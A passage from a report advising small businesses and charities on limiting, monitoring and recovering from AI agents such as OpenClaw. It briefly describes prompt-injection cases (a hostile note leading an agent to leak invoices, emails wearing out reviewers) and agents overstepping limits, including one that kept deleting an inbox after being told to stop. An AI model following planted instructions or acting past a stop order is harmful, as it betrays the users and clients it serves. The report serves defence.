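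The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Other researchers have found people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of emails and travel. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave volunteers 12 requests each and varied how much the screen showed them.

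| Test | Reviewers | Bad requests among those shown | Bad requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding prompts | 1,053 | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short prompt | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, full consequence shown | 20 | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

Bad requests were far more common in the two smaller studies than they would be in an office, which probably kept the reviewers alert. The practice should therefore expect its staff to catch a smaller share of them than these studies suggest. The rarity of bad requests may not explain the whole difference, because Anthropic's testers had to read typed commands, while Yan's participants read plain English.

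Frequent approval prompts also lead people to switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weak review by the user contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved everything in advance, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure, which is common in accountancy practices during filing season.

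An attacker could exploit this habit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers out. For example, a hostile email could make an agent ask for approval of 40 harmless actions before a harmful one.

### Sixty requests a day or three

If each request takes 20 seconds to review, an agent that asks for approval 60 times a day takes up 20 minutes of a reviewer's time, while one that asks three times takes up one minute. The 60 requests also interrupt the reviewer about once every eight minutes over an eight-hour day, which may disrupt their work more than the reviewing itself does.

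Twenty seconds is also optimistic for a careful check. In Hossain and colleagues' study, half of the decisions took more than 33 seconds when the screen showed the full consequence. At that pace, 60 requests would take 33 minutes. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each action, and staff who face 60 requests will probably spend closer to eight seconds than 33 on each. A practice with three requests a day could spend two minutes on each, or six minutes in total.

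Asking for approval less often can therefore improve safety as well as save time. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by modelling a reviewer who tires, though it didn't test the result on people. Fewer requests help only if the practice chooses the right actions to review, and the best guide is whether it could undo the action.

| Action | Can the practice undo it? | Suitable rule |
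|---|---|---|
| Save a draft or label an email | Yes, in seconds | Allow |
| Delete an email | Usually, for a few weeks | Move it to a folder instead |
| Change a client's record | Yes, if the system keeps old versions | Block with a read-only login |
| Cancel an appointment | Partly, since somebody else may take the slot | Ask |
| Send an email | No | Ask |
| Make a payment | Rarely | Block; a partner pays through the bank |

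Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that irreversible actions are rare. According to the software company Cosmic, Anthropic judged 0.8% of agents' actions to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 60 actions a day would need approval about once every two days. An agent that answers clients would need it more often, because every reply it sends is irreversible.

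The practice can sometimes make an irreversible action reversible for a short time. Many mail services can hold outgoing messages for a while before sending them, though this helps only if somebody checks the waiting messages. A bank may also let one person prepare a payment and another release it.

People tend to postpone these choices when they can. Yan let one group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant then asked about an action beyond its task, they approved it 67% of the time. People who had to approve every action approved only 40% of the same actions. The "never" rules stopped everything they covered. If the practice knows that its agent should never make a payment, it should block payments rather than rely on a partner to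 refuse each one.

### What a request should show

A request can look harmless because the harm lies in an earlier step. Hossain and colleagues give the example of an agent that is allowed to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hostile note leads it to copy the raw invoices into a file and then ask to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so an approval prompt that shows only the file name and recipient gives the reviewer no reason to refuse.

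The alternative screen quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact file and recipient, and states what went into the file. Reviewers approved 24% of unsafe requests with this screen and 55% with a short prompt. Most of the improvement came from the extra information, since a plain list of the same facts in time order brought the rate down to 33%. The difference between 33% and 24% could be due to chance. Reviewers using the new screen also refused 14% of legitimate requests, compared with 8% for the short prompt, so a fuller screen may lead to some unnecessary queries for the practice.

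For the practice, the most useful addition to a draft would be a list of the client files the agent opened while writing it. If the list for a reply to one client includes another client's file, the reviewer knows to check the reply for the other client's information. The list should include reference numbers as well as names, because an agent could confuse two clients called Patel. An agent made a similar mistake in a case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, when a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest matching name.

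As with the technical limits, software outside the model has to produce this list and hold the action until a person decides. Yan cites a case that may be the Meta director's deleted inbox. The owner had told her agent to "confirm before acting", and it kept deleting after she told it to stop. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from security agencies in five countries, recommends that the people who design or run an agent, rather than the agent itself, decide when it needs approval.

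Plans may be easier to review than single steps. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The practice could ask its agent for a plan before an unusual job, such as writing to every client about a new deadline. The agent might not follow the approved plan, so the mail service should still block any email the plan doesn't cover.

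### Which records to keep, and where

Nobody will review most of the agent's actions beforehand, so the practice needs records to check afterwards. Four kinds of record cover most of what it would need after an incident.

| Record | Source | What deserves a message to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Actions, including client files opened | Session history and the records system | Many more files in an hour than usual |
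| Accounts used | Sign-in histories of the mail and records services | A sign-in from another machine, or while the agent should be off |
| Outgoing connections | Firewall | Repeated attempts to reach a blocked address |
| Changes to skills, settings and permissions | A nightly comparison with a saved copy | Any change that nobody planned |

By default, OpenClaw stores its logs in a temporary folder and its conversation transcripts in another folder, both on the agent's own machine, according to OpenClaw's *Operator incident response*. An agent that can run commands may be able to alter both, and Pirch and colleagues successfully attacked OpenClaw's security records. The five-country guidance advises giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them.

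A second computer can collect copies every few minutes, using a login that the agent's machine doesn't hold. If the agent's machine sends the copies itself, it needs a login for the storage, which a hijacked agent could use to overwrite them. Some cloud storage can also block deletions for a fixed period. An IT provider could set this up in about half a day.

A copied log can still be wrong if somebody tampered with the harness before it wrote the entry. The histories kept by the mail service, the records system and the firewall are better evidence, because the agent's ordinary logins can't change them. If the agent's log shows one email and the mail service shows two, the practice should rely on the mail service's record.

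Anthropic discovered its earliest break-in about three months after it happened, so six months is a sensible minimum for keeping records. Transcripts contain clients' emails and tax details, so only one or two people should be able to open them, and the practice should delete them when the retention period ends.

A small office can't read all of this every day. The four alerts in the table could go by text message to two named people, along with a fifth for when the records stop arriving, since an intruder may turn off the recording. Everything else can wait for a weekly review of perhaps 15 minutes. The practice should watch normal activity for a few weeks before it sets the thresholds, because staff will soon ignore an alert that goes off every day.

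### OpenAI's 30-minute rule and an empty office

OpenAI changed how it responds to alerts after its staff missed early warnings of the Hugging Face attack. Automated alerts now page researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, they should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert was false. OpenAI is also setting out who may stop a run and who may approve its restart, and it eventually wants systems that shut down severe cases without waiting for a person.

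Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the monitoring tools are designed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so an agent could run for almost an hour after detection. The 30 minutes start when the tools detect the problem, not when it begins. Forlini also reports that OpenAI's new controls add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some of its training.

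A ten-person practice has nobody to page at night. If it closes at 5.30 p.m. and opens at 8.30 a.m., an alert could go unread for 15 hours, or 63 hours over a weekend. OpenAI's agents took less than 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's servers. An office agent is unlikely to do anything that complex, but it could send many emails before anyone reads the alert.

During the day, the practice can use OpenAI's rule almost unchanged. If nobody can explain a serious alert within 30 minutes, whoever is present stops the agent. Stopping the agent disrupts the practice much less than it disrupts OpenAI, because staff can answer the emails themselves. The rule works only if a junior employee is allowed to stop the agent without finding a partner first.

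Outside office hours, the cheapest substitute for supervision is to turn the agent off. Running it only from 8.30 to 5.30 on weekdays cuts its running time from 168 hours a week to 45, which removes about 73% of the total, all of it unsupervised. The timer should be outside the agent's control, for example in the software that runs its virtual machine. Clients who write at night then wait until morning for a reply, as they did before the practice had an agent. A thief with a copied credential can still use it while the machine is off, so the practice should also restrict the agent's logins to office hours where the service allows it.

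Automatic stops limit what an agent can do before anyone reads an alert. Anthropic's auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the process if no one is there to ask. The practice could stop its agent after three blocked actions in a row, 15 minutes on one email or 40 client files in a day, then adjust these limits to just above what a busy day requires. The records system may not have a daily file limit, but the small lookup program described earlier could enforce one.

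A limit on the number of actions an agent can take is useful even when each action looks reasonable. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), warns that an agent can make a wrong decision and then worsen the damage with further actions based on that decision. The limit restricts how many of those actions the agent can take, even if nobody has recognised the first mistake.

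If the practice does need an agent to run overnight, it can pay an IT provider to receive the alerts. The provider needs written authority to stop the agent without asking first, a way to stop it remotely and a list of the logins to cancel. A partner should trigger an alert on a Sunday evening to find out whether the contract covers a response at that hour or only an email on Monday.

### Recovery, step by step

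One page of instructions, printed or saved somewhere the agent can't reach, is enough for a small office. Rehearsing them once takes an hour or two. The steps below assume that the practice's agent has followed instructions in a hostile email.

1. Stop the agent from outside the chat. On a Mac, OpenClaw advises quitting its app if the app supervises the gateway; otherwise the owner ends the gateway process. Anyone unsure how to do this can disconnect the machine from the network, but should leave it switched on, because some systems empty their temporary folders at restart and the log would go too.
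2. Revoke the agent's credentials from a different computer. Start with the mail and records logins, then cancel the model provider's key and any messaging accounts. A new password doesn't always end sessions that are already open, so sign those out as well. If the gateway may have been open to outsiders, replace its password too.
3. Preserve the records before repairing anything. Copy the log, the transcripts, the settings and the installed skills, and download the histories from the mail and records services before they expire. Write down the times, the version of OpenClaw and who did what.
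4. Work out what changed and restore it. Use a backup from before the first harmful action, and try it on one client's file before restoring the rest.
5. Notify the people affected, alongside any legal notice to the regulator. Tell each client what the agent disclosed or changed, when it happened and what to do now. The list may include strangers, such as the other customer in the gym case.
6. Restart only when somebody can explain the cause and has removed it. After OpenAI's hasty restart in July, its agents were back online within about a day.

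Step 4 depends on choices the practice made earlier. The backups need a separate login that neither the agent nor the partner's everyday account can use. A synchronised folder copies a deletion to every machine, so it doesn't count as a backup. The practice also needs some older copies. If it keeps only 30 days of backups and discovers a false bank detail after three months, every copy will contain the mistake.

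Restoring a whole system can erase legitimate work. If the agent damaged 12 records at noon and the practice restores everything to the previous night, it also loses the staff's work from that morning. Restoring only the 12 records avoids this, but somebody has to identify them from the system's history, which is much easier if the agent has its own login. The practice should also reinstall the harness and discard any memory saved since the hostile email arrived, or the email's instructions may return with the restored files.

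A backup can't retrieve a sent email. The practice can ask the recipient to delete it, but can't check that they have. If the agent made a payment, a partner should call the bank immediately, because the chance of recovering the money usually falls once the recipient has moved it. For emails and payments, most of the protection has to come before the agent acts, from a blocked permission or from a reviewer who has only a few requests to read.

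## Which safeguards are proportionate to which use?

Limits on an agent's access that take little money or effort are worth having for almost any use. Safeguards that take a lot of either are worthwhile only when a failure could do serious harm, and in those cases it is often better to narrow the use or not use an agent. Official guides give little help with this choice because most guides about agents are written for large organisations, and most guides for small businesses do not cover agents.

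### Official guides and their readers

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is the most detailed guide. Six security agencies from five countries published it in May 2026, and one of them, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), labels it as being for government, infrastructure operators and other large organisations. Appendix A lists 18 things an organisation should have in place before it introduces an agent.

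A ten-person office could manage about six of these safeguards with ordinary IT skills, including strong logins, least privilege and a tested plan for incidents. Others, such as checking that every message between components is intact and recent, need an engineer. One prerequisite is that owners use only components they fully understand, and no small office could honestly claim to fully understand OpenClaw.

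The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) lists safeguards separately for individuals and organisations. Individuals should keep OpenClaw off devices that hold sensitive data, run it without administrator rights and install skills only from sources they can verify. Most people could do this in an afternoon. Organisations should also issue short-lived credentials from a secure store and send all outgoing connections through a proxy, a program that checks each one against a policy. A small office would probably have to pay its IT provider for both.

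Singapore's advisory has no list for very small firms, so a sole trader has to decide which of its lists applies to her. If she holds customers' data, the organisations' list is the better starting point, because the agency gives stricter advice to organisations on the grounds that a break-in could do more harm.

The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Smarter Automation, Safer Outcomes* (2026) is for small and medium-sized businesses with little or no technical expertise. A small office could follow most of the guide's ten steps, such as keeping a list of its agents and giving each one its own login. Monitoring agents in real time and filtering sensitive data out of their replies would be harder. The guide identifies least privilege as the best defence. It doesn't estimate what any step costs.

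It also suggests questions for an agent's provider, including whether the agent has its own login and how to delete something from its memory. These suit the seller of a finished product, but a practice that runs OpenClaw has to answer most of them itself.

Two small-business guides from the Australian Signals Directorate do not explain how to limit an agent that the business runs itself. *Artificial intelligence for small business*, written with New Zealand's cyber security agency and an Australian small-business association, covers cloud services such as ChatGPT. Its nine-point checklist is mostly about what data a business shares and how the vendor handles it. *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) is about criminals who use AI.

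| Guide | Intended readers | Main demand concerning agents | Feasible without security staff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | Large organisations and government | Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks only, after 18 prerequisites | About a third of the prerequisites |
| Singapore's advisory | Individuals and organisations | Keep OpenClaw away from sensitive data | The individuals' list; part of the organisations' list |
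| Cyber Readiness Institute | Small and medium-sized businesses | Least privilege, and approval for high-risk actions | Most of it |
| Australian guide to AI for small business | Small businesses using cloud AI | None specific to agents | Yes |

The Australian Signals Directorate's *ISM* (2026), a security manual used mainly by government, has useful advice for small firms, though few will read it. It now recommends that only administrators be able to connect outside applications to staff accounts, and that organisations review those connections at least every six months. An employee makes such a connection when she clicks "allow" to link an agent to her work mailbox. Many office email services let an administrator stop staff from doing this in a few minutes, which also helps with agents that staff install without telling anyone.

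*Agentic AI harnesses*, which the Australian Signals Directorate published in September, covers how a harness affects security, governance and operational risk. Researchers at the United Nations University list what an organisation should record about its harness, including its tools, which actions need approval, what each credential gives access to and how long sessions last. A small office can add these details to the page it keeps on the agent's permissions.

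In the United States, NIST has been adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI and plans separate versions for single agents and groups of agents. The catalogue was written for federal agencies, so small firms will probably need a much shorter version. NIST's introductory guide to cyber security for small businesses came out in early 2024, more than a year before OpenClaw existed.

Newer frameworks also leave more to the reader's judgement. Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026) reports that Australia has replaced eight fixed practices with a flexible, risk-based framework, and that the country's 400 or so registered assessors concentrate on governments and big businesses. Flexibility should suit small organisations, but they are the least likely to have someone who can decide which safeguards to leave out.

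### Should small firms use agents only for low-risk tasks?

The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but they don't define either term. Read strictly, the advice rules out much of what small firms want from an agent. The Cyber Readiness Institute gives typical examples: an agent that emails customers about delayed deliveries, one that researches sales leads and drafts messages to them, and one that sends new clients a contract. All three handle information about other people, and two of them send messages without further help. The accountancy practice's agent can only save drafts, but the advice would rule it out too because it opens tax records.

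The Institute's advice is inconsistent about whether a person should approve emails to customers. One of its ten steps requires approval, but its delivery agent sends an apology and a discount code automatically. Approval would make the agent slower and safer. A shop might reasonably skip approval if the agent could only insert an order number into a fixed template, but not if it could write its own text.

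There are good reasons for the strict advice. Nobody can make a model immune to hostile instructions, and a small firm has few ways to judge how reliable its agent is. The agencies also say that security practices and standards for agents still need to mature. But their rule puts a read-only lookup of a customer's address in the same category as unrestricted access to the customer's file. If the rule excludes nearly every useful task, owners may ignore it and also miss the advice on permissions.

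Australia has since given smaller firms softer advice. In a July statement also addressed to small and medium-sized businesses, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended starting with clearly defined, lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy and privileges. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* recommends increasing access in phases, which suggests that agents need not be limited to the safest tasks permanently.

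Expanding an agent's use in phases requires evidence that the last phase went well, and small offices collect that evidence slowly. Suppose the practice's agent drafts 20 replies a day for 60 working days, and staff find no serious error in any of the 1,200 drafts. The true error rate could still be as high as about one in 400, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a year's 4,600 replies would include 11 or 12 serious errors. Three months without a serious error therefore justifies continuing with drafts, but not letting the agent send them unchecked.

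The agencies' advice works best as a starting point. An agent that handles sensitive data needs tighter limits, but it may still be acceptable if it can only read a few fields and save a draft. For health records, children's records and any data that could put a person in danger, a small organisation should follow the advice strictly, because it could do little to repair the harm.

### Rating a use with four questions

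*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* recommends classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Likelihood is the hardest for a small organisation to estimate, so it can begin with four questions it is able to answer:

- What does the agent read? Private data raises the possible harm, and text from strangers raises the chance of an attack.
- What can it change? The answer should come from its permissions, not its instructions.
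- Can the organisation undo the change, and how quickly?
- Who else could be hurt, including people who never agreed to deal with an agent?

The last question matters because owners easily overlook it. In the Australian gym case, the user got what they wanted, but a stranger lost a place on a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate now advises people to review and approve an agent's actions, particularly those that may affect other users or outside services.

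An organisation should refuse any use in which the agent could do serious, irreversible harm before a person or separate software checks the action. This simple rule is safer than scoring each answer and adding up the points, because a total can hide a serious problem. For example, a payroll agent might read only internal files and harm only a few people, yet one wrong payment run could empty the account.

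| Proposed use at the practice | What it reads | What it can change | Can the practice undo it? | Who else could be hurt? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise new tax guidance | Official web pages | Nothing | Not needed | Clients, if staff rely on a mistake | Allow; staff check the source |
| File supplier invoices | Mail from suppliers | Folders and labels | Yes | Hardly anyone | Allow with basic limits |
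| Draft replies to clients | Clients' mail and tax records | Drafts | Yes, until staff send them | Clients | Allow with all the limits and a review |
| Rearrange appointments | Diary and clients' mail | Other people's bookings | Partly | Clients who lose a slot | Ask before each cancellation |
| Send replies unchecked | Clients' mail and tax records | What clients receive | No | Clients | Refuse |
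| Pay suppliers | Invoices from outside | Bank balance | Rarely | Suppliers and staff | Refuse |
| Rank job applicants | CVs from strangers | Who gets an interview | Seldom | Applicants | Refuse |

The practice should rate each use before and after it adds limits. The drafting agent would fail the rule if it used the staff's shared login, because it could change every client's record. It passes if it has its own read-only login and cannot send mail outside the office. The practice should also repeat the rating when someone connects a new tool, since one extra permission can allow an agent that files invoices to pay them.

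The method relies on the owner knowing what each permission allows. If the practice can't tell what a login can do, it should assume the worst until it has tested the login.

### What a safeguard costs and what it saves

Once a use has passed, the practice can compare what each safeguard costs per year with the loss it prevents. The expected loss is the chance of an incident multiplied by its cost. If the practice faces a 10% chance each year of an incident that would cost it £40,000, its expected loss is £4,000 a year. The figures here are invented, because nobody has measured the real chances for an office agent.

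Suppose a read-only login cuts the chance to 3%. It costs £300 in the first year: £120 for an extra user on the records system and three hours of an IT provider's time at £60 an hour. A monitoring service that watches the agent day and night would cost another £6,000 and cut the chance to 1%.

| Safeguards in place | Yearly cost of the latest addition | Chance of the loss each year | Expected yearly loss | Expected loss it removes | Chance of at least one such loss in ten years |
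|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10% | £4,000 | – | 65% |
| Read-only login | £300 | 3% | £1,200 | £2,800 | 26% |
| Login and monitoring | £6,000 | 1% | £400 | £800 | 10% |

The login removes £2,800 of expected loss for £300, a net gain of £2,500. The monitoring removes a further £800 for £6,000, so on these figures it would leave the practice £5,200 a year worse off. Monitoring would look better if assessed without the login, because cutting the chance of loss by the same two-thirds, from 10% to 3.3%, would remove about £2,670. That is still less than half its price. An organisation should therefore assess the cheapest strong safeguard first and judge each further one by what it adds.

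The 10% is a guess, but the calculation is useful even with rough figures. If the login always cuts the chance by 70%, it pays for itself whenever the original chance is above about 1.1%, so the practice could have overestimated its risk by a factor of nine and still be right to buy the login. The monitoring would pay for itself only if the chance were at least 22.5% with the login already in place.

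The cost of this safeguard is staff time, so a partner who looks only at invoices will think it is free. Copying each approved draft takes half a minute. At 20 replies a day over 230 working days, that adds up to 38 hours, or about £960 at £25 an hour. This is more than three times the cost of the login, though the safeguard may still be worth paying for.

The £40,000 includes only the practice's own losses, such as repairs, compensation and lost business. If the same incident also exposed 200 clients' records and cost each client an average of £100 in time, worry and fraud that nobody repays, the total loss would rise by £20,000 to £60,000. The login would then remove £4,200 of expected loss and the monitoring £1,200.

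The calculation should include harm to clients because they bear it without having chosen the agent. Some harms have no obvious price, so the amounts are debatable, but leaving them out values them at zero. For the monitoring to be worth £6,000, the total harm to everyone would have to reach £300,000. Compensation the practice expects to pay should be counted only once, either as its own loss or as the clients'.

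### The Gordon–Loeb ceiling

The comparison above applies to one safeguard at a time. In 2002, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a model of how much an organisation should spend in total to prevent a loss. They found that, for the kinds of safeguard they examined, the right amount is never more than about 37% of the expected loss.

The model starts with a chance v of an incident that would cost L, so the expected loss is vL. Spending z lowers the chance to S(z). More spending is worthwhile as long as an extra pound reduces the expected loss by more than a pound, and the best amount is where an extra pound reduces it by exactly a pound.

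One simple curve shows where the 37% comes from. Suppose every extra pound cuts the remaining chance by the same proportion, so that S(z) = v·e^(−az), where a measures how effective the spending is. The net gain is:

vL(1 − e^(−az)) − z

This is greatest when z = ln(avL)/a, if avL is greater than 1. Dividing that z by vL gives the best spending as a share of the expected loss, which is ln(x)/x, where x = avL. The share peaks at 1/e, or 36.8%, when x equals e, about 2.72. If x is 1 or less, the safeguard is too ineffective to justify any spending.

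For the practice, the ceiling is 36.8% of its £4,000 expected loss, or about £1,470 a year, but this is not a recommended budget. If £300 removes most of the risk, spending the other £1,170 could easily be a waste. The practice can reject the £6,000 service without using the model, because the service costs more than the entire expected loss.

The result assumes that the organisation can spend any amount, that each extra pound achieves less than the one before, and that spending changes the chance of an incident but not its size. It also assumes that the organisation cares only about the average outcome and its own losses. Yuliy Baryshnikov later proved that the ceiling holds for every curve on which extra spending never becomes proportionally more effective.

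That limit does not hold for every curve. In 2006 Jan Willemson constructed one that met Gordon and Loeb's original conditions but for which the best level of spending was up to 50% of the expected loss. After he relaxed the conditions slightly, he found examples that approached 100%. Real safeguards can behave this way too, because some, such as a virtual machine, give no protection until they are fully in place. If the practice could remove its whole £4,000 expected loss for £2,000, but any smaller amount achieved nothing, it should spend the £2,000, which is 50% of the expected loss.

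Harm to outsiders also raises the ceiling, by at most 37% of the expected harm, as Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues found when they added it to the model in 2015. A 10% chance of £20,000 in harm to the clients is an expected harm of £2,000, so the practice's ceiling would rise by about £740 to roughly £2,200. For a small organisation, the model is mainly useful as a warning that a quote well above a third of any plausible loss needs a specific justification, such as a safeguard that works only when complete.

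### When one loss would close the firm

In any year, this risk will cost the practice either nothing or £40,000, never the £4,000 average. A large company with hundreds of similar risks can treat the average as a running cost, but a firm with £30,000 in reserve may not survive long enough for good years to balance a bad one.

If the incident would close the firm, the loss is also more than £40,000, because it includes ten jobs, the value of the partners' business and the disruption to clients in the middle of a tax year. A 3% chance of closure each year becomes a 26% chance over ten years. A partner could reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid that risk, much as homeowners buy fire insurance although insurers pay out less than they collect.

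That doesn't make the £6,000 service the right purchase. It would cost £60,000 over ten years and still leave a 10% chance of closure. Reducing the largest possible loss usually achieves more. The practice could limit the agent's access to the clients it is currently dealing with, give it no access to the bank account and keep a backup that no everyday login can delete. If a single mistake could still close the firm after that, the practice should not use the agent for this work, however low the expected loss appears.

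The practice should include insurance in this calculation only after its insurer has confirmed the cover in writing.

### Three sets of safeguards

The table gives starting points for three invented organisations: a self-employed garden designer, the accountancy practice and a housing charity with 80 staff. The setup times are estimates and assume an outside IT provider does the harder work.

| Safeguard | Sole trader | Ten-person practice | 80-person charity |
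|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Separate user account or rented server | Separate computer with a virtual machine | One virtual machine per team's agent |
| Access | Own logins, with no customer files | Read-only login for current clients | Separate logins per team, with no case files |
| Skills | None, or one she can read | One vetted skill | A short list approved by the IT lead |
| Outgoing messages | Drafts only | Drafts that staff check and send | Drafts; a manager approves mass mailings |
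| Internet access | Only the sites the agent needs, if she can set it up | Allowlist | Allowlist with records of blocked attempts |
| Monitoring | A weekly look at account histories | Copied logs, five alerts and a weekly review | The same, with the IT provider on call at night |
| Running hours | While she is at work | Office hours | Office hours, unless the provider is watching |
| Responsibility | Herself | Two named people | One owner per agent, and a register of all agents |
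| Spending | Prepaid credit | £75 a month, then a hard stop | A separate cap for each agent |
| Setup | Half a day to a day | Two to four days | Two to three weeks, spread over several months |

### The sole trader

The garden designer could use an agent to compare plant suppliers, organise her own notes and draft quotations. She should not give it her bank login, the password to her main email account, or authority to accept contracts or file her tax return. The email account needs particular care because anyone who controls it can usually reset her other passwords.

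Her time is the main cost. Half an hour of updates each week is 26 hours a year, or £780 if she values an hour at £30. If the agent saves her only 20 minutes a week, she is better off without it, even if nothing ever goes wrong.

A managed product is the better choice if she would skip those updates, because its developer maintains the harness for her. She still has to limit what she connects to it. Before buying, she can ask the Cyber Readiness Institute's questions about the agent's login, its memory and what happens to her data if she stops using the product.

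She may need neither, because an online booking page can arrange site visits and most accounting software can send repeat invoices. These tools do the same thing every time and don't follow instructions hidden in an email. They can't write a quotation for an unusual garden, but she may prefer to write that herself.

### The accountancy practice

The practice should not let the agent make payments, send unchecked replies, change client records or make decisions about job applicants. It should also refuse requests to send a client's entire file anywhere, because no routine reply needs the whole file.

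Whether its drafting agent is worth running depends on how much time it saves. The estimate below uses the times given earlier in the report and hourly rates of £25 for staff and £60 for the IT provider.

| Yearly cost of the practice's agent | Amount |
|---|---|
| Setup: 24 hours of the provider's time, spread over three years | £480 |
| Weekly updates and log review: 39 hours | £975 |
| Replacing credentials and maintaining the virtual machine: 16 hours | £400 |
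| Copying approved drafts: 38 hours | £960 |
| Hosted model, at the spending cap | £900 |
| Extra login for the records system | £120 |
| Total | About £3,800 |

If the agent saves two minutes on each of 4,600 replies, after allowing for the time staff spend checking drafts, the time saved is also worth about £3,800. The practice would then break even before counting incidents, and the remaining £1,200 of expected loss would put it behind. At three minutes a reply, the time saved is worth £5,750 and the practice is about £700 ahead. At four minutes, it is around £2,600 ahead. The decision therefore depends on a difference of a minute or two per email, which the practice can measure in a fortnight's trial using invented clients.

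Savings that depend on removing safeguards don't make an agent worthwhile. If the agent sent its own replies, the practice would save the £960 cost of copying and most of the cost of checking, but it would risk the irreversible errors that led it to refuse this use.

In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the six agencies also advise organisations to consider the full range of solutions for repetitive work, including getting rid of low-value processes. Many of the emails the practice receives are from clients asking how much they owe and when it is due. If its accounting software has a client portal that shows both, many of these clients won't need to email. A portal has its own security flaws, and some clients will still write, but because it doesn't compose replies, it can't put one client's figures into another's letter.

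A managed product would suit the practice if its IT provider couldn't maintain a virtual machine. If nobody has time to review drafts in January, when British tax returns are due and a wrong figure would do the most harm, the practice should switch the agent off for the month.

### The housing charity

A charity with 80 staff may have more to lose than the practice and less money to spend on safeguards. Its case files could include health conditions, debts and the addresses of people hiding from violent partners. It should not let an agent access those files, decide who gets help, or handle reports that someone may be in danger. The charity should not base this decision on an expected-loss calculation, because a leaked address could lead to someone's death.

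Agents could still help with grant research, minutes of ordinary meetings and newsletter drafts. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore recommends several narrow agents instead of one with broad access, which suits a charity whose teams already do separate work. The fundraising agent then cannot open the housing team's folders. Each additional agent needs updates and an owner, so the charity may be able to manage three but not ten.

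With 80 people, the charity also has to deal with agents it didn't choose. It should let only an administrator connect outside applications to staff accounts, and keep a register of each agent's purpose, owner and logins. The rules should also cover volunteers, particularly if they use their own laptops. Singapore's agency also advises testing controls by trying to break them, which the IT provider could do before launch.

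Monitoring that makes no financial sense for the practice may make sense for the charity. Suppose an agent handles the records of 3,000 donors, and an incident would cost the charity £60,000 and each donor £100, or £360,000 in total. The £6,000 service, which cuts the yearly chance of an incident from 3% to 1%, would reduce the expected loss by £7,200. The net gain of £1,200 is small, and it disappears if the agent can do its work with only donors' names and postcodes. The charity should therefore try to reduce the data before reassessing whether the monitoring is worth its cost.

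If the charity already pays for an office suite with a built-in agent, that product will often be the better choice. It can use the charity's existing staff accounts and permissions, and there is one less system to maintain. But it can also find every document that staff can open, including sensitive files, such as a payroll spreadsheet, that someone once shared with the whole office. The charity should tidy its shared folders before turning the agent on, starting with anything open to all staff.

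Donation receipts, rota reminders and thank-you letters follow fixed rules, so ordinary automation can handle them. The charity should not run an agent in a team where nobody will take responsibility for it, because alerts will probably go unanswered. It can reconsider when someone on that team has the time and authority to switch the agent off.
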